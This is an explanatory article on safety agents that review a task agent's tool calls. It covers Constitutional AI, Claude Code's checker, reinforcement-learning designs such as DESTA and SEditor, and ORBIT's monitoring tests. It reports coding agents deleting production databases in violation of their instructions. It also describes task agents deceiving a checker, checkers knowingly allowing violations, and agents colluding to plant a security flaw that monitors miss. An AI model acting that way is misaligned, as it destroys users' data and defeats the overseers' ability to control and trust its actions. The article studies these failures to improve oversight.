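# Using a separate safety agent to constrain a task agent, and whether agents collude to get past it

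## What is a constitution-holding agent, and what would count as collusion against it?

A constitution-holding agent, or safety agent, is an AI model whose only job is to enforce a written set of rules, called the constitution, on another AI model. The other model, called the task agent, does work such as repairing software, and its developers and users judge it by whether it succeeds. Before the task agent can act, the safety agent reviews the proposed action and decides whether to allow it.

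Companies already sell products that work roughly this way. Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has used a separate checking model by default on most plans since August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Cursor, which makes a competing tool, has put its own classifier agent between its coding agents and the actions they propose. Because the checker and the agent it checks are both AI models, often from the same developer, they might work together to defeat the check. Evidence on whether they do is hard to interpret without a clear idea of what would count as collusion.

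### Models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. By itself it can only write. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a command line or a database, and let it work through a job in many steps, reading the result of each step before it chooses the next. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. It writes a structured request, called a tool call, and other software carries out the operation and returns the result. A developer can put a second model between the request and the operation.

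In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored higher. Suppose a task agent is rewarded for getting services running again. If a forbidden shortcut also gets them running, and nothing in the reward counts against it, training gives the agent no reason to avoid it. For conversational assistants, the reward often comes from a preference model, which has learned to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer.

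### Three places for a constitution

Developers first used the word "constitution" for a training method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. The usual method took tens of thousands of human judgements, and they replaced the ones about harm with around ten principles in plain English.

The researchers trained the assistant in two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The same model then criticised its answer in the light of a principle, rewrote it, and repeated the process with other principles drawn at random. The researchers trained a model on the final rewrites. In the second stage, this model produced two answers to each prompt, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained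 a preference model on those choices and on human judgements about helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

The 2022 method uses a judge with a constitution, but only during training. Once the assistant is in use, nothing in the method compares its actions with the list, and the principles remain only as tendencies in the model. The same is true of the much longer document that Anthropic published in January 2026, which adds reasons to what had been a list of bare principles. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), more than ten times that of the standing instructions published for one Claude model of the time. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to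 write training examples and rank possible responses. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document.

A constitution can also sit in the task agent's own prompt, the instructions it receives for a job. This is the easiest option to set up, since it takes a few sentences and no second model. But then only the task agent reads the rules, and it weighs them against everything else in its context, including the goal. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe rules in the prompt as an instruction and not a binding incentive, because nothing happens to an agent that ignores them.

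Two accidents show that an agent can delete data even when its instructions forbid it. In April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. The deletion, which included the backups, took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from Replit, another coding platform, wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes. The Replit story relies on the customer's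 own posts. The two accidents also don't give a failure rate, since nobody counts the sessions in which an agent obeys such an instruction.

The remaining place is a separate safety agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which a second model judges the riskier tool calls before they run. Its instructions include more than twenty kinds of action to block, a few exceptions, and guidance on how to tell whether the user authorised something. It sees the user's messages and the tool calls but not the task agent's commentary, because the engineers feared that the task agent could talk it into a bad decision.

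The safety agent's verdict is its decision to allow a proposed action, block it, change it or refer it to a person. When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the task agent why, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session it normally returns to asking the user. A miss is a violation that the safety agent lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless action that it blocks. A stricter safety agent usually has fewer misses but more false alarms, and every deployed one makes both kinds of error. Anthropic's early version missed 17% of a small set of real overreaching actions.

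A safety agent is a language model reading text, so it can misread its rules. Outside enforcement instead relies on rules applied by software or institutions that the agents can neither alter nor argue with. Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation. If a user tells Claude in conversation not to push code, the checking model treats that as a reason to block, but the instruction can be lost if the software later shortens the conversation to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary software applies regardless of any model's output.

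A single Claude Code session can have a constitution in all three of these places: one in the model's training, one in the user's prompt, and one in a list given to a second model. When somebody reports that "a constitution" did or did not restrain an agent, it's worth asking which one they mean.

### Why give the rules to somebody else?

Long before AI, offices adopted the rule that the person who prepares a payment should not be the person who approves it. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the general principle, separation of duties, as the rule that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. An organisation can fix the roles in advance, so that payroll clerks never hold approval rights. It can also apply the principle to each action as it happens. Under the two-person rule, for example, any authorised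 person may start an operation, but a different authorised person has to complete it. A safety agent that reviews tool calls as they come resembles the two-person rule, except that a model takes the second person's role.

The case for separation in AI starts with the task agent's training and instructions, which both push it to finish the job and so make any rule that prevents it from finishing an obstacle. Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about how much its action will affect. Hostile text in a file or web page may have hijacked it, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. A check on the action itself can work in all four cases because the checker does not have to discover the motive.

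A human could do the checking, and in most tools a human used to. But Anthropic found that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but a reviewer who approves nearly everything offers little protection.

Separation of duties can still fail if people collude, though. The principle assumes that malicious collusion between two people is much less likely than misconduct by one, according to the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets the rules for federal managers in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), accepts that separating duties reduces the risk of managers overriding controls but "cannot absolutely prevent it because of the risk of collusion".

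How much protection the safety agent adds depends on how well the assumption holds for models. Suppose a task agent proposes a forbidden deletion in one job out of 100, and the safety agent misses one forbidden deletion in ten. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the task agent's errors, one job in 1,000 ends in lost data. If the safety agent misses exactly the cases that the task agent gets wrong, one job in 100 ends in lost data, the same rate as with no safety agent.

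The analogy with an office is weaker for AI agents because an auditor and a clerk are always different people, while two agents may be closely related models or even the same model. By default, Claude Code has one Claude model review the actions of another, and when the usual checker is unavailable, Anthropic sometimes uses the same model for both the task and the review. This is not evidence of collusion.

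### A worked example: the failing booking service

Suppose a company's booking service keeps crashing, and the company assigns a coding agent to repair it. This is the task agent, and it succeeds if the service runs again. A safety agent reviews the task agent's tool calls under a constitution with the rule that no agent may delete production data without a person's approval. Production data are the live records customers depend on, not test copies.

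The task agent traces the crashes to a table of damaged booking records. Repairing the records would take hours, but deleting the table would restore the service in seconds, so the task agent sends a tool call to delete it. The safety agent should block the call or refer it to a person. Allowing it would be a miss. If the task agent had instead asked to delete a scratch copy it made ten minutes earlier, blocking the call would be a false alarm.

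The example resembles real incidents such as PocketOS. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. When the company graded the harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, it gave deleting rows from a production database as an example of a 7.

### What "collusion" means between AI agents

Economists and lawyers have long argued over what "collusion" means. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, find no universal definition, but say that it generally means secretive cooperation between parties at somebody else's expense. For AI, they widen it to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. One reason is that it is hard to say that a simple trading program intends anything, and existing law may not cover what it does. Another is that colluding firms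 are rivals who overcome their rivalry, whereas AI agents may have shared a goal from the start, one that people would not want them to pursue together.

When a safety check is involved, it is more useful to define collusion more narrowly, as coordination between agents that serves their ends and defeats a rule or check set by the people in charge. Those ends can be as modest as finishing a repair. Cooperation alone isn't collusion, since task agents on the same job ought to help each other.

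Agents can also collude tacitly, without exchanging any messages about it. The standard example is pricing software. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted to collude. As is typical of tacit collusion, investigators can see the outcome but must infer the coordination.

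### Four ways for the check to fail

In the booking records example, the safety agent might allow the deletion because the task agent deceived it. Here the task agent had worked out that the table held live bookings but led the safety agent to believe that the table held test data. The safety agent then applied its rule faithfully to that false belief. However serious this is, it isn't collusion, because the task agent acted alone. It also differs from an honest mistake, in which the task agent passes on a false belief that it holds itself.

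Alternatively, the safety agent may have recognised production data, seen no sign of a person's approval, and knowingly allowed the deletion. This is collusion between the safety agent and the task agent, even if the two never communicated. "Knowingly" here can mean something an investigator can look for, rather than a claim about machine minds. For example, the safety agent's written reasoning might identify the violation just before its verdict allows it, or the safety agent might block the same deletion whenever a different kind of agent proposes it.

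Lenient checking is weaker than collusion but easily confused with it. A lenient checker judges another model more favourably than the evidence warrants, perhaps without recognising any violation. For example, it might accept a weak excuse that it would have rejected from an unfamiliar source. The bookings are lost either way, but calling this collusion would take further evidence.

Large jobs often involve several task agents, which can also collude with each other against the safety agent. Suppose three task agents share the repair. They agree that the records must be deleted, and they coordinate what they propose and report so that the deletion gets past the safety agent, which has acted in good faith throughout. Claude Code's checker reviews messages between agents, although by default Anthropic allows messages between agents in the same session, which they need in order to share work.

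Several agents can also produce the deletion without any such agreement, for instance when a coordinator divides the job so that none of them sees the whole. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, argue that tests of individual agents miss cases like this, where each part does well by its own measure but the system does badly. These cases show a serious design fault, but they don't count as collusion.

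The last possibility is a shared blind spot, an error both models make because they are similar. The table's name looks like that of a test copy, so the task agent takes it for one, and so does the safety agent, which was trained on much of the same material. Neither agent has deceived or helped the other. Hammond and colleagues treat correlated failures of similar systems as a separate danger from collusion, and note that two systems' decisions can move together either because the systems communicate or because a common cause acts on both. Shared training is such a cause, so two models with the same blind spot would look very well coordinated to somebody who saw only their joint errors.

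It is collusion when the safety agent knowingly favours a task agent, or when task agents work together to get past it. The other two cases, a lone task agent deceiving the safety agent and a blind spot the agents share, are not collusion.

### Telling them apart

Whatever the cause, the log shows a tool call for the deletion, a verdict allowing it, and the bookings deleted. A study that counts such events measures how often the check fails but not why, and the right fix depends on the cause. For example, using a checker from a different developer may fix a shared blind spot but may do little to stop three task agents that have agreed on a plan.

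To find out why the safety agent allowed the deletion, a researcher has to change one condition and run the case again. If the safety agent blocks the deletion once it can inspect the database itself, it had been relying on false information, and the researcher then has to establish whether the task agent knew the information was false. If the safety agent's verdict on an identical tool call depends on which agent sent it, it is favouring one sender over another. Cutting contact between task agents should stop a deletion that depended on them planning together, but it would not stop tacit collusion. Replacing the safety agent with an unrelated one is less conclusive. If the replacement catches what the original missed, the original may have shared a blind spot with the task agent, or it may have been lenient towards a related agent.

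Reading the safety agent's reasoning also helps, but it can mislead. When Anthropic's engineers reviewed their checker's misses, they found that in most of those they examined, it had correctly identified the danger, including deletions, and allowed the action anyway. They explained that the checker had found something in the session that resembled the user's consent and had not checked whether it covered the action. A quick reader could mistake this for a safety agent knowingly letting a task agent off. In the booking example, a manager might have written "get rid of whatever is breaking this", and the safety agent might have taken that as approval to delete the table. It would have seen the danger and broken the rule without coordinating with anyone.

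## How can safety and task success be divided between two learning agents?

Researchers in reinforcement learning were separating safety from task success by 2021, years before coding tools came with checking models. Their agents steer simulated cars and landers. The environment penalizes an agent whenever it breaks a rule, much as it rewards progress on the task, and no agent reads a written constitution. These systems are far simpler than a checker for a coding agent, but each agent's objective is a formula, so researchers can work out where the two objectives conflict and where they coincide.

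### One agent with a limit on cost

The standard method uses a single agent. Researchers model its world as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost and a limit. In the booking example, the cost might be 1 for each deletion of live records and 0 for everything else. The problem is then to

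maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, C(π) is the total cost it runs up on average, and d is the limit. Later steps usually count for slightly less than earlier ones.

Ordinary training algorithms maximise one number, so researchers usually fold the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". At a price of 20, an action that adds 0.1 to the expected cost has to earn at least 2 in extra reward to be worth taking. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it after each round of training:

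new λ = λ + α(C(π) − d), but never below zero

Here α sets the speed of adjustment. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

The penalty weight on safety violations and the agent's behaviour tend to oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces this to the update rule, which adds up past violations. The weight keeps rising while the safety cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit. The agent then becomes more cautious than it needs to be, the weight falls, and the agent starts taking risks again. In one run with a simulated robot, the cost and the weight swung up and down throughout training. The paper's method damps the swings by making the weight also respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing,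 as many industrial controllers do.

The 2020 remedy helped but didn't eliminate the instability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, found that the remedy depends heavily on hand-picked settings that rarely carry over between tasks. Their own controller, which estimates and cancels disturbances, cut violation rates by up to 74% on benchmark tasks. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the instability "a broadly recognized challenge", even for algorithms with only one multiplier to adjust.

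Even if the penalty weight were perfectly stable, the limit would apply only to an average. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, point out that such a limit lets the agent enter unsafe states occasionally, and that relatively safe steps can offset a dangerous one. With a limit of 0.01 deletions per job, a coding agent could wipe the live bookings in one job out of 100 and still satisfy the constraint.

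### DESTA: a second agent that can take control

*DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023; first version 2021) assigns task success to a Task Agent and safety to a Safety Agent. At each step, the Task Agent proposes an action, and the Safety Agent either lets it run or takes control and replaces it with its own. The environment returns a reward and a cost for the action that ran, and the agents learn from the result. The Task Agent explores partly at random, but the Safety Agent's actions contain no randomness, so taking control also stops exploration where a random move could be dangerous.

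The two objectives are:

Task Agent: maximise the expected sum of γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)

Safety Agent: maximise the expected sum of γᵗ · (−L(sₜ, aₜ) − c · Iₜ)

In both lines, sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action that actually runs, whichever agent chose it. The discount γ is just below 1 and makes later steps count for less. The reward is r and the violation cost is L. Iₜ is 1 if the Safety Agent takes control at that step and 0 otherwise. Neither agent's objective has a term for the other agent's goal.

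The constant c is a penalty that the Safety Agent receives for every intervention. Without it, the Safety Agent could take control at every step, and the Task Agent might never get anything done. The penalty means that the Safety Agent should intervene only when it expects this to reduce present and future violations by more than c.

Suppose each violation counts as 1 and the penalty for intervening, c, is 0.10. The Task Agent proposes a command with 0.30 expected violations, and the Safety Agent has an alternative with 0.05. Intervening avoids 0.25 expected violations for a penalty of 0.10, a net gain of 0.15, so the Safety Agent takes control. If the proposed command had only 0.08 expected violations, intervening would avoid 0.03 for the same penalty, a net loss of 0.07. The Safety Agent would then let the command run even though it has a safer one.

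Whether intervening is worthwhile depends on the size of c relative to the weight on a violation. If the designer gave each violation a weight of 10, avoiding 0.03 of a violation would be worth 0.30, enough to justify intervening. In the paper's experiments, c was 5 in a maze where the penalty for a violation was 100, and 0.1 in a grid game where the penalty for entering a dangerous square was 10. If the algorithm used those values unscaled, intervening was worthwhile once it avoided 0.05 of a violation in the maze, or 0.01 in the grid game.

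Mguni and colleagues write that the Safety Agent sees the proposed action before deciding whether to intervene. In their pseudocode, though, that decision depends only on the current state. A safety agent built that way would learn which states are dangerous, but it would not evaluate the proposed action.

### What the convergence theorems cover

Mguni and colleagues prove that the Safety Agent's learning converges. Their first theorem shows that, for any fixed Task Agent policy, a repeated calculation converges to the best value the Safety Agent can achieve against that policy. The second covers a version that learns from experience, which reaches the same kind of solution with probability 1 if the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. The third extends the result to a Safety Agent that estimates values as a weighted sum of fixed features, and bounds the resulting error.

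The proofs assume that the system's long-run statistics do not drift and that there is a limit on how fast rewards can grow. A Task Agent that is still learning changes those statistics with every update, so the theorems fit a safety agent added to a finished Task Agent better than they fit two agents that learn together. The experiments also used neural networks, which the third theorem doesn't cover. Training was unstable when the researchers tried to learn the intervention rule and the value estimates at the same time, so they trained a separate policy only to decide whether to intervene, which brought the number of policies to three.

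The researchers tested DESTA in three small simulated worlds. In Shortest Safe Route, a maze of one-way paths, the agent gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 5 for each step. The shortest path crossed a zone where each stop had a 50% chance of a violation. DESTA learned the best safe route faster than all six rival methods, which tended to cut through the zone for the higher reward. The researchers also added a Safety Agent to an agent that had learned from reward alone, and the pair solved the maze safely. In Lunar Lander, where a violation meant drifting too far sideways, DESTA had the lowest safety cost and the best score. It also had the lowest safety cost in Frozen Lake, a grid with hidden dangers and an unreliable reward signal. These results show that the division of labour can work in simple games, but not whether it would work for agents with many more possible actions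 or for rules that are harder to express as a number.

### SEditor: a second agent that edits the action

Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, objected that DESTA's agents hardly cooperate, because only one of them has control at any moment. In their system, called SEditor, a utility maximiser policy proposes an action and a safety editor policy adds a correction to it. The correction may be small, such as a slight turn of the wheel when a car is heading for an obstacle, but the editor can change the action completely if necessary.

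The utility maximiser's objective is the task reward that follows from the edited action. The editor maximises

λ · S(s, a) − max(0, Q(s, â) − Q(s, a))

where â is the proposal and a is the edited action. S is the expected future safety score, which is zero with no violations and negative otherwise. Q is the expected future task reward. The second part is a penalty for lost task value, and it disappears if the edited action is at least as good for the task as the proposal.

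Suppose an edit would prevent 0.04 expected violations but lose 0.5 in task value. If λ is 2, the safety gain is worth 0.08, so the editor does better by leaving the action alone. If λ is 20, the gain is worth 0.8, so the editor does better by making the edit. SEditor adjusts λ as the one-agent method does, raising it when violations exceed the target.

Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on two car-racing tasks and 12 tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot-navigation problems. They allowed one violation per 2,000 steps, a limit 50 times stricter than in the original Safety Gym experiments. They scored each method by its task performance relative to an unconstrained agent, with a deduction for exceeding the violation limit. SEditor averaged 1.10. The next best method, at 0.67, was a single policy with a Lagrange multiplier and a network of twice the usual size, so network size alone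 does not explain SEditor's advantage. On some tasks, SEditor committed violations up to 200 times less often than the unconstrained agent while succeeding about as often. It scored only 0.57 in the race with obstacles, but the other methods scored far lower.

When the researchers replaced the editor's penalty for lost task value with a penalty for the distance between the two actions, the Safety Gym results barely changed, but the agent almost stopped improving in the race with obstacles. Violation rates still swung around the target at times.

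### Later designs: fixed limits on risk

Researchers have kept the two-part design since 2025, but several have replaced the penalty for intervening with a fixed rule. *Guardian* (2025) pairs a Learner that explores freely with a Guardian that corrects its actions, and reports record results on a set of Atari games. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect safety filter does not reduce the task agent's performance in the long run. A perfect filter replaces every action that would take the agent out of the set of states from which it can stay safe, and leaves all other actions unchanged.

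The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. If the task agent proposes a forbidden action, something else happens instead, so the best policy it can learn in this filtered environment is also the best safe policy in the real one. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, training starts from a safe state, and the environment does not change over time.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximations with a simulated car. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop the car safely, and it allowed no violations across five runs of each of two tasks. The other used a learned estimate of danger and allowed some violations, but fewer than either comparison method. With either filter, the task agents earned at least as much reward as the comparison methods.

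Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) note in *RECREG* that if the safety agent wrongly permits an unsafe action early in training, the action may earn a high reward, and the task agent can get stuck proposing it. Recovery RL, an older two-policy system, doesn't discourage rejected proposals, because it credits each one with whatever its replacement achieved. RECREG gives them a value of zero. Because the method assumes that rewards are never negative, a rejected proposal can't look better than a permitted one.

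RECREG trains a task policy for reward and a backup policy only to minimise the chance of ever breaking the rule. When the task policy proposes an action, the system estimates the chance of a violation if that action runs and the backup policy then takes over. The action runs if that chance is below the limit for the step; otherwise, the backup policy acts instead. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the limits for all the steps add up to no more than, for example, 1%, the total chance of a violation also stays within 1%. This holds for any task policy, as long as the starting point is safe enough and the risk estimates are right.

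The system's weak point is its risk estimates. It met its safety target in almost all cases in small simulated worlds, and most of the exceptions came in the larger of these worlds, where risk is harder to estimate.

### Where the two agents' interests coincide

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the two have no reason to cooperate. Neither DESTA nor SEditor is such a game, and Mguni and colleagues call DESTA "nonzero-sum". Most of the time no safety violation is likely, and both of DESTA's agents do best if the Safety Agent doesn't intervene, as the designers intended.

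But the overlap extends to some risky actions too. If the command with 0.08 expected violations runs, the Task Agent gets the action it proposed and the Safety Agent is 0.07 better off than if it had intervened, while the people who wanted fewer violations can expect 0.03 more. The same is true of any proposal that helps with the task and has an avoidable risk below c. This is an inference from the formulas, and neither paper reports it or tests whether the agents learn to exploit it.

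Small risks can also add up. Ten commands like that one would add 0.30 expected violations, more than the 0.25 that the Safety Agent avoided by stopping the single risky command. Stopping all ten would incur penalties totaling 1.00. The Safety Agent plans ahead, but this helps only if one intervention can prevent several of the commands. The Task Agent has no reason to avoid them, since they run and earn their full reward.

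None of this is collusion, because the Safety Agent is responding to a penalty that its designers set and doesn't need to coordinate with the Task Agent. But it does mean that the two agents can gain together in a way that leaves the designers worse off, which is the starting point for economic models of collusion.

The shared interest is more direct in SEditor, because its editor loses when the task goes worse, whereas DESTA's Safety Agent gains nothing from the task and only avoids the penalty c for acting. But SEditor also corrects an editor that gives way too often. If violations exceed the target, λ rises and giving way is penalized more heavily, while DESTA's c stays at the value the designer set. This correction responds to the average violation rate, so it may do little about a rare disaster.

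RECREG removes the safety agent's incentive to hold back to avoid a penalty for intervening. Its backup policy receives no penalty for acting and no reward from the task, and it takes control when the estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit. However, the designer has to supply good risk estimates.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead gives an agent and its overseer the same reward. The agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, the overseer chooses whether to trust it or step in, and an action can be corrected only if the agent asks and the overseer steps in. Both receive a large penalty if an unsafe action runs and a small one for each question and each intervention. The researchers trained two language models separately, with one standing in for the human overseer. At risky moments, the agent learned to ask 99.4% of the time and the overseer to step in 99.8% of the time.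 At safe moments, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

The two models learned to match each other's choices without exchanging messages. This made the system safer in this case because the shared reward counted the violations that mattered. If the designers had left some harm off the list of unsafe actions, both models would have learned from the same reward to avoid the charges and let that harm happen.

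## How are safety agents built around language models, and how well do they work?

In DESTA and similar systems, the environment reports each violation as a number, but a safety agent that checks a coding tool has only a written rule, a proposed tool call and some surrounding text. It has to work out from these whether the rule forbids the call. How well this works depends on how the rule is written, what text the safety agent sees, and what happens after it reaches a verdict.

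### From a written rule to a checker's instructions

In the booking example, the rule is that no agent may delete production data without a person's approval. The rule doesn't specify whether last night's backup counts as production data, or whether "get rid of whatever is breaking this" counts as approval. A model that has to apply the rule will decide these questions based on its training, and two models may decide differently.

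*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco AI Defense settles such questions in advance. For content moderation, the team writes a separate constitution for each category of harm. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. It sets out what must be present for something to count as harassment and how to combine those elements into a decision, and it includes rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The classification instructions, the guidelines for human labellers, the customer documentation and the test cases all come from this one document, so a change to a rule reaches all of them.

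Berlin and Swanda look for remaining gaps by giving the same constitution and the same conversations to models from different vendors. If the models disagree about a conversation, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a passage in the constitution and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. They then rerun the test. A team testing the booking rule this way might find that models disagree about a table that was copied from the live database a year ago and that one monthly report still uses. The team would add a ruling on such copies and use the case to test the safety agent.

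Berlin and Swanda tested the method on real ChatGPT conversations. With one-paragraph definitions, models disagreed with a reference model on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the model and the category. With the full constitutions, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. People found the long documents harder to apply. On a separate benchmark, three human annotators who had the constitution for non-violent crime did not all agree on the label for 301 conversations per 1,000, compared with 84 for three models.

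Models that agree can still be wrong, particularly if they share a blind spot, which is why Berlin and Swanda insist on models from different vendors. Even with the full constitution, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, disagreed about ten times as often as the larger ones. Developers have good reason to choose a small, cheap model as the safety agent, since it may have to judge every action. But a small model may not be able to follow a constitution that is long enough to settle the hard cases.

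### Where the check takes place

A safety agent can review a job at several points. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for personal assistants with four separate guards, one each for the task agent's plan, the parameters of its tool calls, what it writes to long-term memory, and its final response.

In the booking example, the guard on the plan would check a plan such as "stop the service, delete the damaged table, restart" and could object before the task agent had changed anything. The guard on tool calls would check the actual deletion command. The guard on memory might catch a false note saying that the table is only a test copy, which could mislead agents on later jobs. The guard on the final response would check the report to the user only after the bookings had been deleted.

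Checking the task agent's plan gives the earliest warning, but the agent may not follow its plan. Checking its tool calls shows what it is about to do, but may not reveal why. Most of the systems researchers have tested check tool calls, often along with messages.

A safety agent can also do more than approve or refuse. In PSG-Agent, the guard that checks the plan can pass it, send it back for replanning, or patch it by limiting a tool's parameters or how often the task agent may call it. For the booking repair, a patch might restrict the database tool to reading until someone approves a deletion. The task agent could keep diagnosing the fault in the meantime, which an outright refusal might prevent.

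### What the safety agent reads, and whether it remembers

More context should help a safety agent judge an action. Without the user's messages, it can't know whether anybody approved the deletion. But the task agent writes much of that context and can use it to influence the verdict, which is why Claude Code's checker doesn't see the task agent's commentary. Using a better model as the checker doesn't remove the problem. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* that checks of agents' messages can be circumvented even when advanced models run them.

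A safety agent can judge each action on its own or keep a record of what came before. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly, using a framework of the same name for testing attacks and defences in multi-agent systems. In its main coding test, agents running on GPT-5.4 fix different faults in the same software. The researchers instructed a single agent to plant a security flaw while it worked in one version of the test, and two agents to plant the flaw together in another.

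Both safety agents ran on a much smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, which gave each message or tool call a suspicion score between 0 and 1. If the score was 0.5 or higher, ordinary software blocked the action and notified the task agent. The monitor received only the current action, while the guardian also received everything the same task agent had produced earlier. A third defence used no safety agent and instead put a security warning in the task agents' prompts.

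The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded. The last column comes from a browser test in which the user asks for something harmful and the task agents run on Qwen3-235B, an open model.

| Defence | One agent told to plant a flaw | Two agents told to plant one together | Harmful request from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 36% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 40% | 7% |
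| Monitor (no memory) | 12% | 30% | 10% |
| Guardian (with memory) | 12% | 34% | 9% |

In ORBIT, rules in the task agent's prompt worked about as well as a separate safety agent when the harmful request came from the user. When the task agent already had instructions to do harm, the rules made no measurable difference, whereas both safety agents cut the attack's success rate by 60 percentage points. This is ORBIT's best evidence for using a separate safety agent, because it shows that one still works when the task agent doesn't follow the rules.

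Memory made no difference to the results with a single compromised agent, and neither safety agent offered measurable protection against two agents working together. Hagag and colleagues explain that each agent's changes can look harmless because the flaw exists only once they are combined. The guardian's memory kept a separate history for each agent, so it never saw both halves together. The paper's list of things for the safety agents to block also includes injected instructions and compromised agents, but not collusion. A guardian with a shared history and instructions to look for joint plans might do better, but ORBIT did not test one.

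Each condition in the coding test had only 50 cases, so the monitor's effect on colluding agents could plausibly be anything from a 14-point reduction to a 14-point increase. Its effects on the two kinds of attack differed by much more than that uncertainty, by 60 points with a range of 40 to 80. Because the researchers told the agents to collude, the test measures whether a safety agent can stop collusion, not whether agents would choose to collude. The attacks also followed fixed templates and did not adapt to the defence, which the researchers say probably makes the defences look better than they are.

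The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. These blocks had little effect on the work because the task agents tried another approach. The rate at which they fixed faults fell only from 55.5% to 52.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raising the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the monitor's false alarms from 27 to 3 across the 50 harmless tasks, but it let the single compromised agent succeed in 30% of cases instead of 12%.

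### Replacing the model's judgement with formal rules

In ORBIT, a model produces the score but ordinary software does the blocking, so the task agent can't ignore a verdict. Software can also make the judgement if developers can write the rule precisely enough.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions. Developers write the rules in a small formal language with terms such as Before and After. In this language, the booking rule would require a person to approve the deletion of a live table before any call that deletes it.

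Agent-C keeps a trace, which lists the tool calls so far along with their inputs, their outputs and the relevant records. When the task agent proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It adds the call provisionally to the trace.
2. It translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
3. It passes the formulas to a solver, a program that works out whether they can all be true at once.
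4. If they can't, the call breaks a rule, and Agent-C makes the model generate a different one.

With open models, Agent-C can go back to the part of the call that caused the problem, such as a single argument. With closed models such as Claude, it has to ask for the whole call again, because the providers don't release the word-by-word probabilities needed to redo only part of it. If every attempt fails, the task agent receives an error and the forbidden call never runs.

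The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs for a retailer and an airline, and compared it with two other checks, AgentSpec and DynaGuard. In AgentSpec, developers also write formal rules, each with a trigger, conditions and a response such as rejecting the call. But these rules cannot refer to the records that tools read and change, so a rule can't depend on whether an order belongs to the customer asking about it. DynaGuard is closer to a safety agent as defined here, because it uses a separate language model to read the policy in English and judge whether the task agent is following it.

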